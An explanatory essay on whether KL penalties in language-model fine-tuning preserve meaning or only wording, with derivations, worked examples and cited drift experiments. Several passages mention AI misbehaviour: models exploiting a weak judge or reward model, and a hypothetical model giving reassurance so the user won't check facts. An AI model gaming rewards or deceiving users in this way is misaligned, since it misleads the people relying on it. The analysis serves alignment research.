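# Do per-token penalties preserve a language model's meaning or only its wording?

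## What a per-token penalty measures

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After first training a model on books and web pages, developers usually fine-tune it before release. They train it further on a smaller set of examples, or on scores for its own answers, so that it follows instructions, solves mathematics problems or declines dangerous requests. Many fine-tuning recipes include a penalty that grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from those of a frozen earlier copy, called the reference model. Developers also care whether the tuned model still takes the same positions and has the same aims, and keeping the token probabilities close may not preserve these.

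### The reference model and the reasons for staying near it

To produce text, a model draws one token from its next-token probabilities, appends it to what came before, and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product, with one factor for each of its n tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Here π stands for the model in training and ρ for the reference model. The two are usually identical at the start, and training then changes only π.

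*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) made the penalty a standard part of preference tuning. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues wanted the model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a happy or vividly descriptive style. They asked people to pick the best of four continuations and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the picks. Reinforcement learning then raised the probability of text that scored well. In a trial with an automatic sentiment score and no penalty, GPT-2 scored highly but stopped producing coherent English, writing strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

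Keeping text fluent is only one reason for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this as a main reason to keep the tuned model close to the original, along with preserving the variety of its answers. However, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model against a weak AI judge at four penalty strengths between 0.001 and 0.1. A stronger judge's scores showed that the model still learned to exploit the weak judge's mistakes at every strength.

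Developers also want to prevent forgetting, the loss of skills that fine-tuning does not train. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an experiment by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the divergence between the original and the tuned model closely predicted the drop in performance on earlier tasks (R² = 0.96).

### The divergence and the objective

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs:

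KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ], summed over all responses y

The KL divergence between the tuned model's distribution and the reference model's is zero only if the two are identical. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. If the reference model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question half the time and the tuned model answers "yes" 99% of the time, the divergence is 0.99 · log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64 nats.

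The standard objective of preference tuning sets this quantity against the reward r:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ ρ(· | x) )

The expectation runs over training prompts x and over responses y that the tuned model itself writes, and the divergence is likewise averaged over those prompts. The penalty strength β sets the exchange rate between reward and divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give the known solution to this problem:

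π⋆(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal tuned model, in other words, takes each response's probability under the reference model and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the reward alone. Two responses with equal reward keep their old ratio, whatever they mean. Two responses with different rewards can change places dramatically: Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to a standard deviation of one and used β = 0.1 for one of their summarisation tasks, and at that setting a one-point advantage in reward multiplies the relative odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000. Real training stops well short of the ideal solution, but the formula makes clear that a penalty of ordinary strength leaves a determined reward plenty of room.

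### From whole responses to single tokens

The objective concerns whole responses, while a per-token penalty charges the model position by position. The chain rule of probability connects them. Write hₜ for the prompt together with all tokens before position t. Since the probability of a response is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and so is the log-ratio between the two models:

log [ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ] = Σₜ log [ π(yₜ | hₜ) / ρ(yₜ | hₜ) ]

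Now average both sides over responses from the tuned model. The left side becomes the divergence of the whole response. On the right, once hₜ is fixed, the average of each term over the next token is by definition the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that point. Hence:

KL( π(· | x) ‖ ρ(· | x) ) = E[ Σₜ KL( π(· | hₜ) ‖ ρ(· | hₜ) ) ]

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) use this identity in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* to treat the response-level and token-level views of preference tuning as one problem. Per-token penalties, summed over text that the tuned model writes, therefore capture every difference between the two distributions over whole responses, including differences in meaning.

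The sum does not weight those differences by importance. Suppose the model from the earlier example says "yes" or "no" and then continues for 300 tokens exactly as the reference model would after the same opening. The total penalty is 0.64 nats. A mild change of style that adds 0.05 nats at each of the 300 positions gives a penalty of 15 nats. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) derives the same imbalance for models that learn to check their own reasoning. The penalty for changing how a model writes out an attempt grows with the attempt's length, but the penalty for changing its decision to stop or try again does not.

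A developer who penalizes the average divergence per token, rather than the sum, lets longer answers drift further in total. Ziegler and colleagues let the model they trained to write happy continuations drift by 10 nats over 24 tokens, or roughly 0.4 nats per token. At the same average, a 500-token answer would drift by about 200 nats. A reported divergence therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is a sum or an average.

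### Which model comes first

KL divergence is not symmetric. The objective above puts the tuned model first, which is called the reverse KL. It heavily penalises the tuned model for giving high probability to outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. The forward KL puts the reference model first, and heavily penalises the tuned model for giving very low probability to outputs that the reference model would often produce.

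In the yes-or-no question, moving "yes" from 50% to 99% gives a reverse KL of 0.64 nats and a forward KL of 1.61. If the tuned model never says "no" again, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69 nats, while the forward KL becomes infinite. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning is the reverse KL, so it penalizes a model fairly lightly for dropping one of two answers it used to give.

### Where the penalty enters training

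Nobody can compute the divergence of whole responses exactly, because the number of possible responses has no limit. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes the common substitute, which is to sample responses from the tuned model and average the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for them. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can even be negative when the reference model gives the sampled responses higher probability than the tuned model does. Amini and colleagues propose keeping the sampled text but computing the divergence at each position exactly, over the full vocabulary. This never increases the noise, and it gave steadier estimates in their tests on a GPT-2 model tuned to write positive film reviews.

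In reinforcement learning, the simplest method subtracts the log-ratio from the reward at every token and adds the model's score at the end. Other methods put an estimate of the divergence directly into the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and the penalty's effect then depends on which estimate is used. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the plain log-ratio, placed in the loss, has a gradient that averages to zero when the model trains on its own fresh samples, so it doesn't systematically pull the model toward the reference model. The popular algorithm GRPO uses a different estimate, r − 1 − log r, where r = ρ/π for the sampled token. This estimate does pull the model toward the reference, but its gradient, averaged over the next token, is that of the forward KL at that position instead of the reverse KL in the stated objective.

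DPO, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate penalty term. It rearranges the ideal solution above so that the reward becomes β times the log-ratio between tuned and reference model, plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. For a better response y⁺ and a worse one y⁻ that term cancels, and training minimises

−log σ( β · log [ π(y⁺ | x) / ρ(y⁺ | x) ] − β · log [ π(y⁻ | x) / ρ(y⁻ | x) ] )

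where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reference model sits inside the comparison. The loss asks only that π raise the better response relative to the worse one, measured from where ρ stood, and it looks at nothing but the pairs in the dataset.

In supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates given texts, developers add the penalty to the loss. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) sums the forward KL over the tokens of the training texts and makes the penalty strongest early in training. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) gives an industrial example, a 744-billion-parameter model with a penalty of strength 0.1 toward its frozen base. The report writes the term as a forward KL but evaluates the GRPO-style estimate on a teacher's text. The result is a score that reaches zero when both models give the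 teacher's tokens the same probability. It is not strictly a KL divergence in either direction, because neither π nor ρ wrote the text. The chain rule does not apply to it either, since that requires text from the model that comes first in the divergence.

A penalty of this kind remains the most common form of regularisation in tuning on human preferences, but several recent recipes for models that use tools, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, leave it out, according to Lambert's *Lecture 10*. Lambert explains that rewards a program can verify are much harder to exploit than a reward model, so there is less exploitation to guard against.

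### Only the prompts in training count

Every version of the penalty is an average over some set of prompts, normally the ones in the fine-tuning data. When a model is trained on mathematics, the penalty measures changes in how it answers mathematics questions. It does not measure side effects on the model's answers about other subjects, such as immigration or its own shutdown.

A developer can measure the divergence on different prompts. In *SAFE-DRIFT*, Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) define drift as the forward KL on a separate reference set of prompts on which the model should not change, and they select training examples that keep this drift small. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a variant in which the task loss covers one kind of answer and the penalty covers general chat data. This variant kept the divergence on held-out transcripts to 0.03, comparable to the effect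 of compressing the weights to 4-bit numbers, and preserved a reasoning ability that ordinary fine-tuning had damaged.

There is some evidence that a penalty computed only on the training prompts also limits change on other prompts. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that divergence on the new task's prompts correlated with losses on old tasks. The model uses the same weights for all prompts, so limiting change on some may well limit it on others. However, their result concerns skills, and a model could keep its chemistry score while its views change.

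### Three things "meaning" can refer to

Whether a per-token penalty preserves meaning depends on the sense of "meaning" used. The narrowest sense is the content of a single response, regardless of its wording. In this sense, "the policy failed" means the same as "the policy did not work" but not the same as "the policy worked".

A broader sense of meaning is how the model tends to respond across many prompts: whether it refuses harmful requests, agrees with whatever the user believes, or keeps the same stance when someone rephrases the question. A single response can't show this. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured such tendencies in models that they fine-tuned on mathematics or programming. In two 3-billion-parameter models, supervised fine-tuning without a penalty moved the scores by 4.68 percentage points on average. A weak penalty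 (β = 0.05) reduced this to 4.26 and a strong one (β = 0.5) to 2.29. The penalty undid improvements as well as damage, as one would expect, because it measures only the distance to the reference model.

Finally, researchers can study what a model's internal activations represent by using probes, which are simple classifiers or directions fitted to those activations. Elcock and colleagues found that internal and behavioural changes mostly went together, with correlations of up to 0.95. But during fine-tuning without a penalty, some behaviours, such as flattery of the user, drifted away and then partly came back, even though the distance between the old and new representations kept growing.

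### Two answers

One view is that a per-token penalty doesn't preserve meaning in any of these senses, only wording. Na, Na and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* that KL divergence compares the probability of each token only with the reference model's probability for that same token. If the reference model would call the animal in a picture a "cat", nothing in the formula makes "kitten" a smaller departure than "table". On this view, the penalty keeps a model fluent but doesn't limit how the reward changes its content. An accident at OpenAI fits this description. A coding error by Ziegler and colleagues reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so training pushed the model towards the text people rated worst while keeping it close to natural language. The model wrote fluent, sexually explicit prose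 in reply to any opening, however innocent.

The other answer is that the penalty also preserves meaning, because a model's stances show up in the text it writes. Two models that assign the same probabilities to every text have the same stances, so bringing their probabilities together must at some point bring their stances together too. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep continuations on topic, which is a matter of content, and the dispositions that Elcock and colleagues measured did move back toward the reference model as β grew. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tests the penalty as a safety measure, examining whether regularisation can keep harmful examples in one narrow field from making a model harmful in general, without also blocking harmless learning.

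Both sides can accept the mathematics above. They disagree about how much a model's meaning can change within the divergence that training allows in practice, and about how much a penalty on one set of prompts constrains the model on other prompts.

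## What a small divergence guarantees about meaning

A model cannot change how often it takes a position without changing how often it writes texts that express it. Limiting the divergence between two distributions over texts therefore also limits how far their meanings can differ. However, the limit is loose. Reversing a model's stance on a question can produce a divergence of less than three nats, while changing its vocabulary without changing the meaning can produce one of more than seven.

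### Sorting responses by meaning

We can sort all possible responses to a prompt into classes by meaning. *Propaganda AI* (2025) defines two responses as equivalent if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "The policy failed in 2019" entails "the policy failed", but the reverse does not hold, so the two belong in different classes.

In practice, another model judges the entailment. *Propaganda AI* gives GPT-4o-mini the question and two answers, and the model replies "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes how a program uses such judgements to group sampled responses by meaning. The program compares each response in turn with the existing clusters and starts a new cluster when it finds no mutual entailment. The entropy of the resulting clusters, called semantic entropy,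 is low when a model keeps giving the same answer in different words and high when its answers disagree.

Mutual entailment is a strict test for long texts. Two 300-token essays in favour of a carbon tax will almost never entail each other, since each contains details that the other lacks. Someone who cares only about stance can use coarser classes, such as "for" and "against". The mathematics below works for any way of sorting responses into classes, as long as the prompt and response text together determine the class.

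### Splitting the divergence in two

Write m for the class of a response y, π(m) for the total probability that the tuned model gives to that class, and π(y | m) for the probability of one particular wording once the meaning is fixed. Then π(y) = π(m) · π(y | m), and the same holds for the reference model ρ. The log-ratio between the two models splits accordingly:

log [ π(y) / ρ(y) ] = log [ π(m) / ρ(m) ] + log [ π(y | m) / ρ(y | m) ]

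Averaging both sides over responses from the tuned model gives

KL(text) = KL(meaning) + Σ π(m) · KL(wording given m), summed over all classes m

This is the chain rule again, now dividing a response into its meaning and its wording rather than into tokens. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (Song and Zhu, 2026) uses the same split for agents whose every reply selects one of a few possible next steps, with the selected step replacing m.

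Neither term on the right can be negative, so the divergence between meanings is never larger than the divergence between texts. So it is not true in general that a penalty preserves only wording. The same inequality holds when the reference model comes first in the divergence.

But the penalty responds only to the sum. A divergence of 5 nats may come entirely from paraphrase or entirely from changed meaning. To tell which, a developer has to sample answers from both models, sort them by meaning, and compare the counts. This works for common answers, but an answer that a model gives once in 22,000 tries will probably not appear in a sample of 1,000.

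### How much room a few nats leave

Suppose the reference model argues for a policy in 95% of its answers and against it in 5%, and training reverses these proportions without changing how the model words either position. The divergence is

0.95 · ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.95) = 0.9 · ln 19 ≈ 2.65 nats

Spread over a 300-token answer, this averages less than 0.01 nats per token.

Suppose that an answer contains 20 places where the reference model picks between two synonyms, such as "big" and "large", each with probability one half and independently of the other places. Training shifts each choice to 90% and 10%. Each shift adds 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats, to the divergence, and the 20 together add about 7.4. No reader would notice a difference in content, yet the total is nearly three times the divergence for the reversed stance.

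Pinsker's inequality limits how far any probability can move for a given divergence. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on tuning image generators, states that if the divergence is below δ, no probability can shift by more than √(δ/2). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) concludes that when a reward has a minimum and a maximum, its average can exceed the reference model's average by at most an amount proportional to the square root of the divergence. The same limit applies to the share of answers that flatter the user, because that share is the average of such a score.

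The table gives the limit for several whole-response divergences. The last column works out the exact maximum for the stance that started at 5%.

| Divergence of the whole response | Largest possible shift in any probability | Highest possible share of a stance that began at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 7 percentage points | 8.4% |
| 0.1 nats | 22 percentage points | 17% |
| 1 nat | 71 percentage points | 56% |
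| 3 nats | no limit | 100% |

A divergence of 0.01 nats over a whole response therefore gives a substantial guarantee about meaning. At 0.01 nats per token, however, a 300-token answer accumulates 3 nats, and a divergence that large guarantees nothing about this stance.

The limit is stricter when one response contains many unrelated judgements. Reversing 20 independent stances, each from 95% to 5% probability, would require a divergence of about 53 nats. Judgements in ordinary text are seldom this independent. After an opening sentence against a policy, the reference model will usually go on arguing against it, so the tuned model diverges at the opening and almost not at all afterwards.

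### The price of a rare answer

Suppose the reference model gives some kind of answer with probability ε. A tuned model that always gives that kind of answer must diverge from the reference by at least ln(1/ε). Dropping every other answer and multiplying the remaining probabilities by 1/ε, which leaves their proportions unchanged, achieves this minimum. The log-ratio is then ln(1/ε) for every answer the tuned model gives, so the divergence is also ln(1/ε). The minimum is 3.0 nats for a kind of answer with a 5% share, 6.9 nats for a share of 1 in 1,000, and 10 nats for a share of 1 in 22,000.

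A developer can also reverse a model's stance without training, at the same small divergence, by selecting among the reference model's answers. Drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score produces a divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, according to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). If 5% of the reference model's answers take a minority stance, a batch of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one that does. A developer who keeps such an answer whenever one appears therefore reverses the stance with a divergence of no more than 3.1 nats. Picking the best of 60,000 answers produces a divergence of about 10 nats. A divergence of a few nats is thus enough to produce whatever a fairly short search through the reference model's answers would find.

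Making a rare answer less rare takes much less divergence than making it common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, approximate the divergence needed to raise an output from probability q to a small frequency α as α · ln(α/q). By this formula, raising an answer from one in a million to one in a hundred takes less than 0.1 nats, although the answer becomes 10,000 times as common. Pinsker's inequality doesn't rule this out, because a shift of one percentage point is well within its limit. That shift may be far too large if the answer is dangerous advice.

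Kwa and colleagues give a more general warning about small divergences. It applies to reward models with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extremely high scores are rare, but the divergence needed to reach them grows more slowly than the scores themselves. With such a reward, some model can reach any average score at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero by producing a wildly overrated output a tiny fraction of the time. The result fails if the reward has an upper limit or if extreme scores become rare quickly enough. The two open reward models they examined appeared to be of this safer kind.

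One of their tests also shows the penalty at its most effective. They searched for token strings that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. The best one they found had a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ under the chat model Llama 2. Producing that string just 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A reversed stance in fluent English adds a fifth as much divergence. The penalty depends on how improbable a text is under the reference model, so it strongly discourages gibberish but only weakly discourages a fluently expressed minority opinion.

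### What the ideal tuned model keeps

These costs describe what a model could do within a given divergence. What training aims for depends on the reward as well. For one prompt, the standard objective is E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ). Since r equals β · log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ) = −β · E[ log ( π(y) / ( ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ) ]

The product ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) becomes a probability distribution after division by its sum, Z. Calling that distribution π⋆ gives

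E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆)

Training cannot affect the first term on the right. The second term is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only if π equals π⋆. This proves the formula that Rafailov and colleagues use for the ideal tuned model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially the same proof for agents that act over many steps.

Now let the reward depend only on meaning, so that every response in class m receives the same reward R(m). The ideal distribution separates into two parts:

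π⋆(m) = ρ(m) · exp(R(m)/β) / Z and π⋆(y | m) = ρ(y | m)

When the penalty is combined with a reward for content, the wording within each meaning stays exactly as it was in the reference model, and only the frequency of each meaning changes. A change of wording would add to the divergence without increasing the reward. All of the divergence therefore comes from changes in meaning, which is the opposite of what the penalty's defenders hope for.

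Brown and colleagues derive a version of the solution for single tokens. The ideal model multiplies each next-token probability by a factor that depends on the expected reward, minus future penalties, after that token. If all the possible next tokens leave this expected value unchanged, as in a choice between synonyms, the factor is one.

How far the meanings move depends on β. If the 5% stance earns one point more reward than the 95% stance, the 5% stance's new share is 0.05 · exp(1/β) / (0.05 · exp(1/β) + 0.95).

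| Penalty strength β | New share of the 5% stance | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.04 nats |
| 0.34 | 50% | 0.83 nats |
| 0.2 | 89% | 2.3 nats |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 3.0 nats |

A complete switch adds about 3 nats of divergence and raises the reward by 0.95 points on average. At β = 1 the penalty for those nats is 3 points, which exceeds the gain, so the ideal model moves only a little. At β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.3 points, so the ideal model switches almost completely. Weakening the penalty further would hardly raise the divergence, because the model would already take the same stance almost every time.

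The value 0.34 comes from a rule in GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Two responses become equally likely when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference model. Here that ratio is 1/ln 19. They checked the rule in a small simulation with two good answers, where the less likely answer earned a reward of 1.0 and the more likely one earned 0.75. By the rule, the preference should switch at β ≈ 0.132, and it did switch between 0.15 and 0.10. They point out that developers commonly set β as low as 0.001. At that strength, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the relative odds of two responses by more than 10⁴³.

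Song and Zhu tested the formula for classes by training a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, on two tasks in which each reply chooses the next state from a fixed list. The list contains eight possible safety tests in the first task and 12 checkpoints in the solution of a heat-conduction problem in the second. The reward depended only on the state chosen. They used the rewards and the model's choices before training to predict how much the probability of each choice would change. The predictions correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 for the first task and 0.89 for the second.

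However, Song and Zhu had to fit one number per task to match the size of the changes. The model moved as if the penalty were 3 to 3.5 times its actual strength. In further runs with stronger penalties (β of 1.5 and above), this gap nearly disappeared. They attribute the gap to training that stopped before reaching the optimum, which is further from the starting model when the penalty is weak. A weakly penalised model may therefore keep more of its old stances than the formula predicts, but only because training stopped early. The experiment confirms how the shares of meanings move, but it is little evidence about whether wording stays the same in longer answers, because the model chose its replies from a coded list.

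### A reward for style

Conversely, a reward that depends only on a feature of style, s, leaves the distribution of meanings, m, exactly unchanged if style and meaning are independent in the reference model, so that ρ(m, s) = ρ(m) · ρ(s). The ideal distribution is then ρ(m) · ρ(s) · exp(R(s)/β) / Z, and summing over all styles gives ρ(m). For example, under this condition, rewarding short sentences would make them more common without changing how often the model expresses each opinion.

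In real text, style and meaning are rarely independent. Suppose a reference model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and sounds confident in 60% of its "yes" answers but only 20% of its "no" answers. Training then gives one point for confidence, whatever the answer is, with β = 0.1. Nearly all the ideal model's answers are confident, and because most of the reference model's confident answers were "yes", the share of "yes" rises from 50% to 75%. The total divergence is about 0.92 nats, of which only 0.13 comes from the change in meaning, so someone who saw only the total would have no reason to suspect that the model's stance had changed.

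Reward models learn from human choices between whole texts, so their scores mix content, tone, length and much else. The two clean cases are best seen as the ends of a range. Training on a real reward will usually change both meaning and wording. How much of the divergence comes from changes in meaning depends on what the reward model has learned and on which meanings occur with which styles in the reference model.

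### The reference model as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the ideal solution as a Bayesian update. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of new evidence and rescales the result into a posterior distribution. In the formula for π⋆, the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) takes the place of the likelihood, and the ideal tuned model is the posterior.

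In their main example, the reward of a text is the logarithm of the probability that it is inoffensive. If β is 1, exp(r) is that probability, and π⋆ is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Training a model on the penalised objective means bringing it as close as possible to this posterior, as the term KL(π ‖ π⋆) in the derivation above shows. Statisticians call this kind of approximation variational inference.

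Korbak and colleagues use the interpretation to argue that the penalty is essential to the method. With a reward alone, the best model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even with a flawless reward and perfect training. With the penalty, the target is a whole distribution of texts, which in their view explains why tuned models remain fluent and varied.

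GX-Chen and colleagues accept the formula but are less optimistic about variety. At common penalty strengths, the target distribution is concentrated on very few kinds of answer, so a model can lose its variety by solving the stated problem correctly. The example of the 5% stance fits both accounts, because at β = 0.1 the ideal model keeps all of the reference model's variety in wording within each stance but almost none of its variety in stance.

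The Bayesian reading also shows why staying close to a prior does not protect the opinions in it. Strong evidence overturns a prior, and β sets how strong the evidence is. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update. Bayes' rule also provides no way to detect misleading evidence, such as a reward model's errors. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing β. They also acknowledge that it does not yet explain Bai and colleagues' finding that reward grows roughly with the square root of the divergence during training. Pinsker's inequality also involves a square root, but it only gives an upper limit, which does not explain why training should follow a curve of that shape.

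### Where the guarantee stops

The inequality's guarantee depends on the divergence being small, and a penalty does not ensure that, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove this for the strategies that a model uses to solve mathematics problems. For any fixed penalty strength β, the ideal model uses the best strategy almost exclusively once that strategy's reward advantage divided by β passes a threshold. For the 5% stance, the threshold for a 99.9% share is about 9.9. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, encountered the problem in practice and replaced the penalty with a hard cap on the divergence of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

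Some training recipes weaken the penalty further by replacing the reference model during training. Song and Zhu did so after each of their eight rounds. If every round reached its optimum, eight rounds at β = 0.375 would have the same effect as a single round at 0.047, because each new round measures divergence from the model the previous round produced. To know how far the meanings could have shifted, a developer has to measure the final model's divergence from the original.

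Because the divergence is averaged over prompts, it can also stay small when the model's stance reverses completely on a narrow subject, even one that the training data includes. Suppose that 1% of the training prompts concern immigration and the model's stance reverses completely on all of them. The reversal adds 2.65 nats to the divergence on each of those prompts but only 0.027 nats to the average over all prompts.

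A small divergence guarantees nothing about prompts outside the training data, where there is only evidence about how models generalise. Song and Zhu found that their safety-testing model's new preferences carried over, more weakly, to reworded prompts and related scenarios that were not in its training data. Its answers hardly changed on the physics task, a choice among 12 checkpoints in a heat-conduction problem. This is mildly reassuring about side effects on unrelated subjects, though such a choice is very different from a political stance or an attitude to being shut down.

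Finally, the decomposition covers only meaning that the text and prompt determine, which excludes intent. Two models can have zero divergence on a prompt and write the same reassuring sentence for different reasons, one because the facts support it and the other because it keeps the user from checking. A difference in their aims will show only on prompts where those aims lead to different texts.

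When meaning depends on a listener, the guarantee holds only if the listener interprets texts by a fixed rule, though the rule can be partly random. The data processing inequality shows that applying such a rule to two distributions of texts cannot make them easier to tell apart. But if the listener is another model that trains alongside the speaker, the same words can come to mean something new without any change in their probabilities.

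## Agents that kept fluent English while its meaning changed

Before large language models became common, researchers studied small networks that learned to cooperate by sending each other English sentences. The networks first learned English from human data and were then rewarded for completing a task together. Two experiments, from 2019 and 2020, found that words could change meaning during this second stage, even in fluent sentences. Both tested additions to the training objective meant to keep the English natural, and the 2020 experiment used a KL penalty much like those in preference tuning.

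### Translating through English

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) connected two small translation models. One translated French into English, and the other translated that English into German. After each model had learned its language pair from transcripts of talks, the researchers trained the two together on captions for 30,000 images.

The French-to-English model's reward was the log-probability that its partner gave to the correct German caption after reading the English message. The partner was learning to predict the German from whatever messages it received, and nothing in the reward required those messages to be English. The researchers used the human-written English captions only to measure how far the messages had moved from normal English. They measured this with BLEU, which scores a translation's overlap with a reference translation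 from 0 to 100.

They compared three training conditions. The first used only the German reward. The second added to that reward the log-probability of the English message under a separate language model trained on Wikipedia articles. The third also rewarded messages that helped an image-retrieval model identify the picture being described.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
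| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| German reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With the language-model term | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With the language-model and image terms | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the German reward alone, German improved by 8 points while English fell by almost 15. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) later found the same pattern in the same game, with German up 11.32 points and English down 10.2. The unconstrained messages were often barely English. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket, one message began "a old teaching black watching on the table table", but the German model still produced the correct word for "man".

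Some words had acquired new meanings. One model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human version had "child". No training text connected the two words, so the models must have developed the usage between themselves. Such swaps were less common with the language-model term, and Lee and colleagues saw none after adding images.

The paper illustrates the difference between the conditions with an invented example in which the intended message is "2 elephants and 1 lion". An unconstrained pair of agents might use "floopy globber". With the language-model term, the pair could just as well use "democracy is a political system", provided the German model learned to translate it as a sentence about elephants and a lion. Only the image term would favour something like "a pair of elephants and a large feline".

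The real messages were less extreme, but the language-model term repaired grammar more than content. On a separate set of sentences from talks, adding the term increased the share of determiners (such as "the") the model reproduced, from 57% to 72%. The share of nouns barely changed, from 38% to 39%, and the share of adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. Adding the image term as well brought nouns to 43% and adjectives to 33%.

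BLEU alone doesn't measure how much meaning was lost, because it also falls when a model picks a different word with the same sense. A language model trained on image captions instead of Wikipedia brought English BLEU to 25.05 without any images, above the 23.65 in the table, so part of the shortfall was probably due to style. The image term still improved English with every language model tested.

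### A fluency score and a reference that sees the prompt

The language-model term in this experiment is weaker than the penalties in modern fine-tuning, because the language model never sees the French sentence. Bayes' rule shows what is missing. For a source sentence x and a message y,

log p(y | x) = log p(y) + log p(x | y) − log p(x)

The left side is the term that a reference model would contribute to a penalty if it had read the source. On the right, log p(y) measures fluency, and log p(x | y) measures how well someone could recover the source from the message. The last term is the same for every message, so it doesn't affect which message scores best.

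A fluency score contains only log p(y). It gives "democracy is a political system" the same score whether the French sentence concerns elephants or elections. The image term supplied a substitute for log p(x | y), with the picture standing in for the French. Together, the two terms roughly approximate a reference that has seen the source. (A KL penalty also rewards variety through an entropy term, which Lee and colleagues included separately.)

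"A punk is sitting on a rock" is reasonably fluent, so a fluency score hardly discourages it. But if the original French-to-English model gave "punk" a probability of 1 in 100,000 as the translation of "enfant", an agent that always used it would incur a per-token penalty of about 11.5 nats at that word. Scoring fluency word by word doesn't solve the problem, because the score still ignores the French source. Lee and colleagues also tried word-by-word scoring and got worse results, perhaps because the frequent fluency rewards outweighed the single reward for the translation.

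The experiment is therefore good evidence that fluent English does not always keep its original meaning, but it did not test a penalty for diverging from a reference model that sees the prompt.

### Describing one of two pictures

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested such a penalty. Their speaker was a small captioning network trained on human descriptions of clip-art scenes featuring two children, Mike and Jenny. In each round, the speaker described a target picture, and a listener network had to choose it from a pair. Both earned a reward when the listener chose correctly. The two networks trained together, and in one version the speaker also had a KL penalty for diverging from the original captioner.

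Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the speaker's language can drift:

- *Structural drift* is a loss of fluency or grammar. They measured it by the log-probability of a message under a language model that does not see the picture.
- *Semantic drift* occurs when a message no longer fits the picture in its literal sense, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. They measured it by the log-probability of the message under a captioning model that does see the picture, and by word overlap with human captions.
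- *Pragmatic drift* is a difference between how the trained listener and a person interpret a message. As a rough measure, they used the gap between the two in how often they picked the right picture.

The table gives the results for the harder picture pairs.

| Speaker | Fluency score | Image-conditioned score | Trained listener correct | Humans correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original captioner | −8.63 | −7.72 | 77% | 78% |
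| Tuned without a KL penalty | −442.00 | −279.55 | 82% | 62% |
| Tuned with a KL penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 | 79% | 69% |

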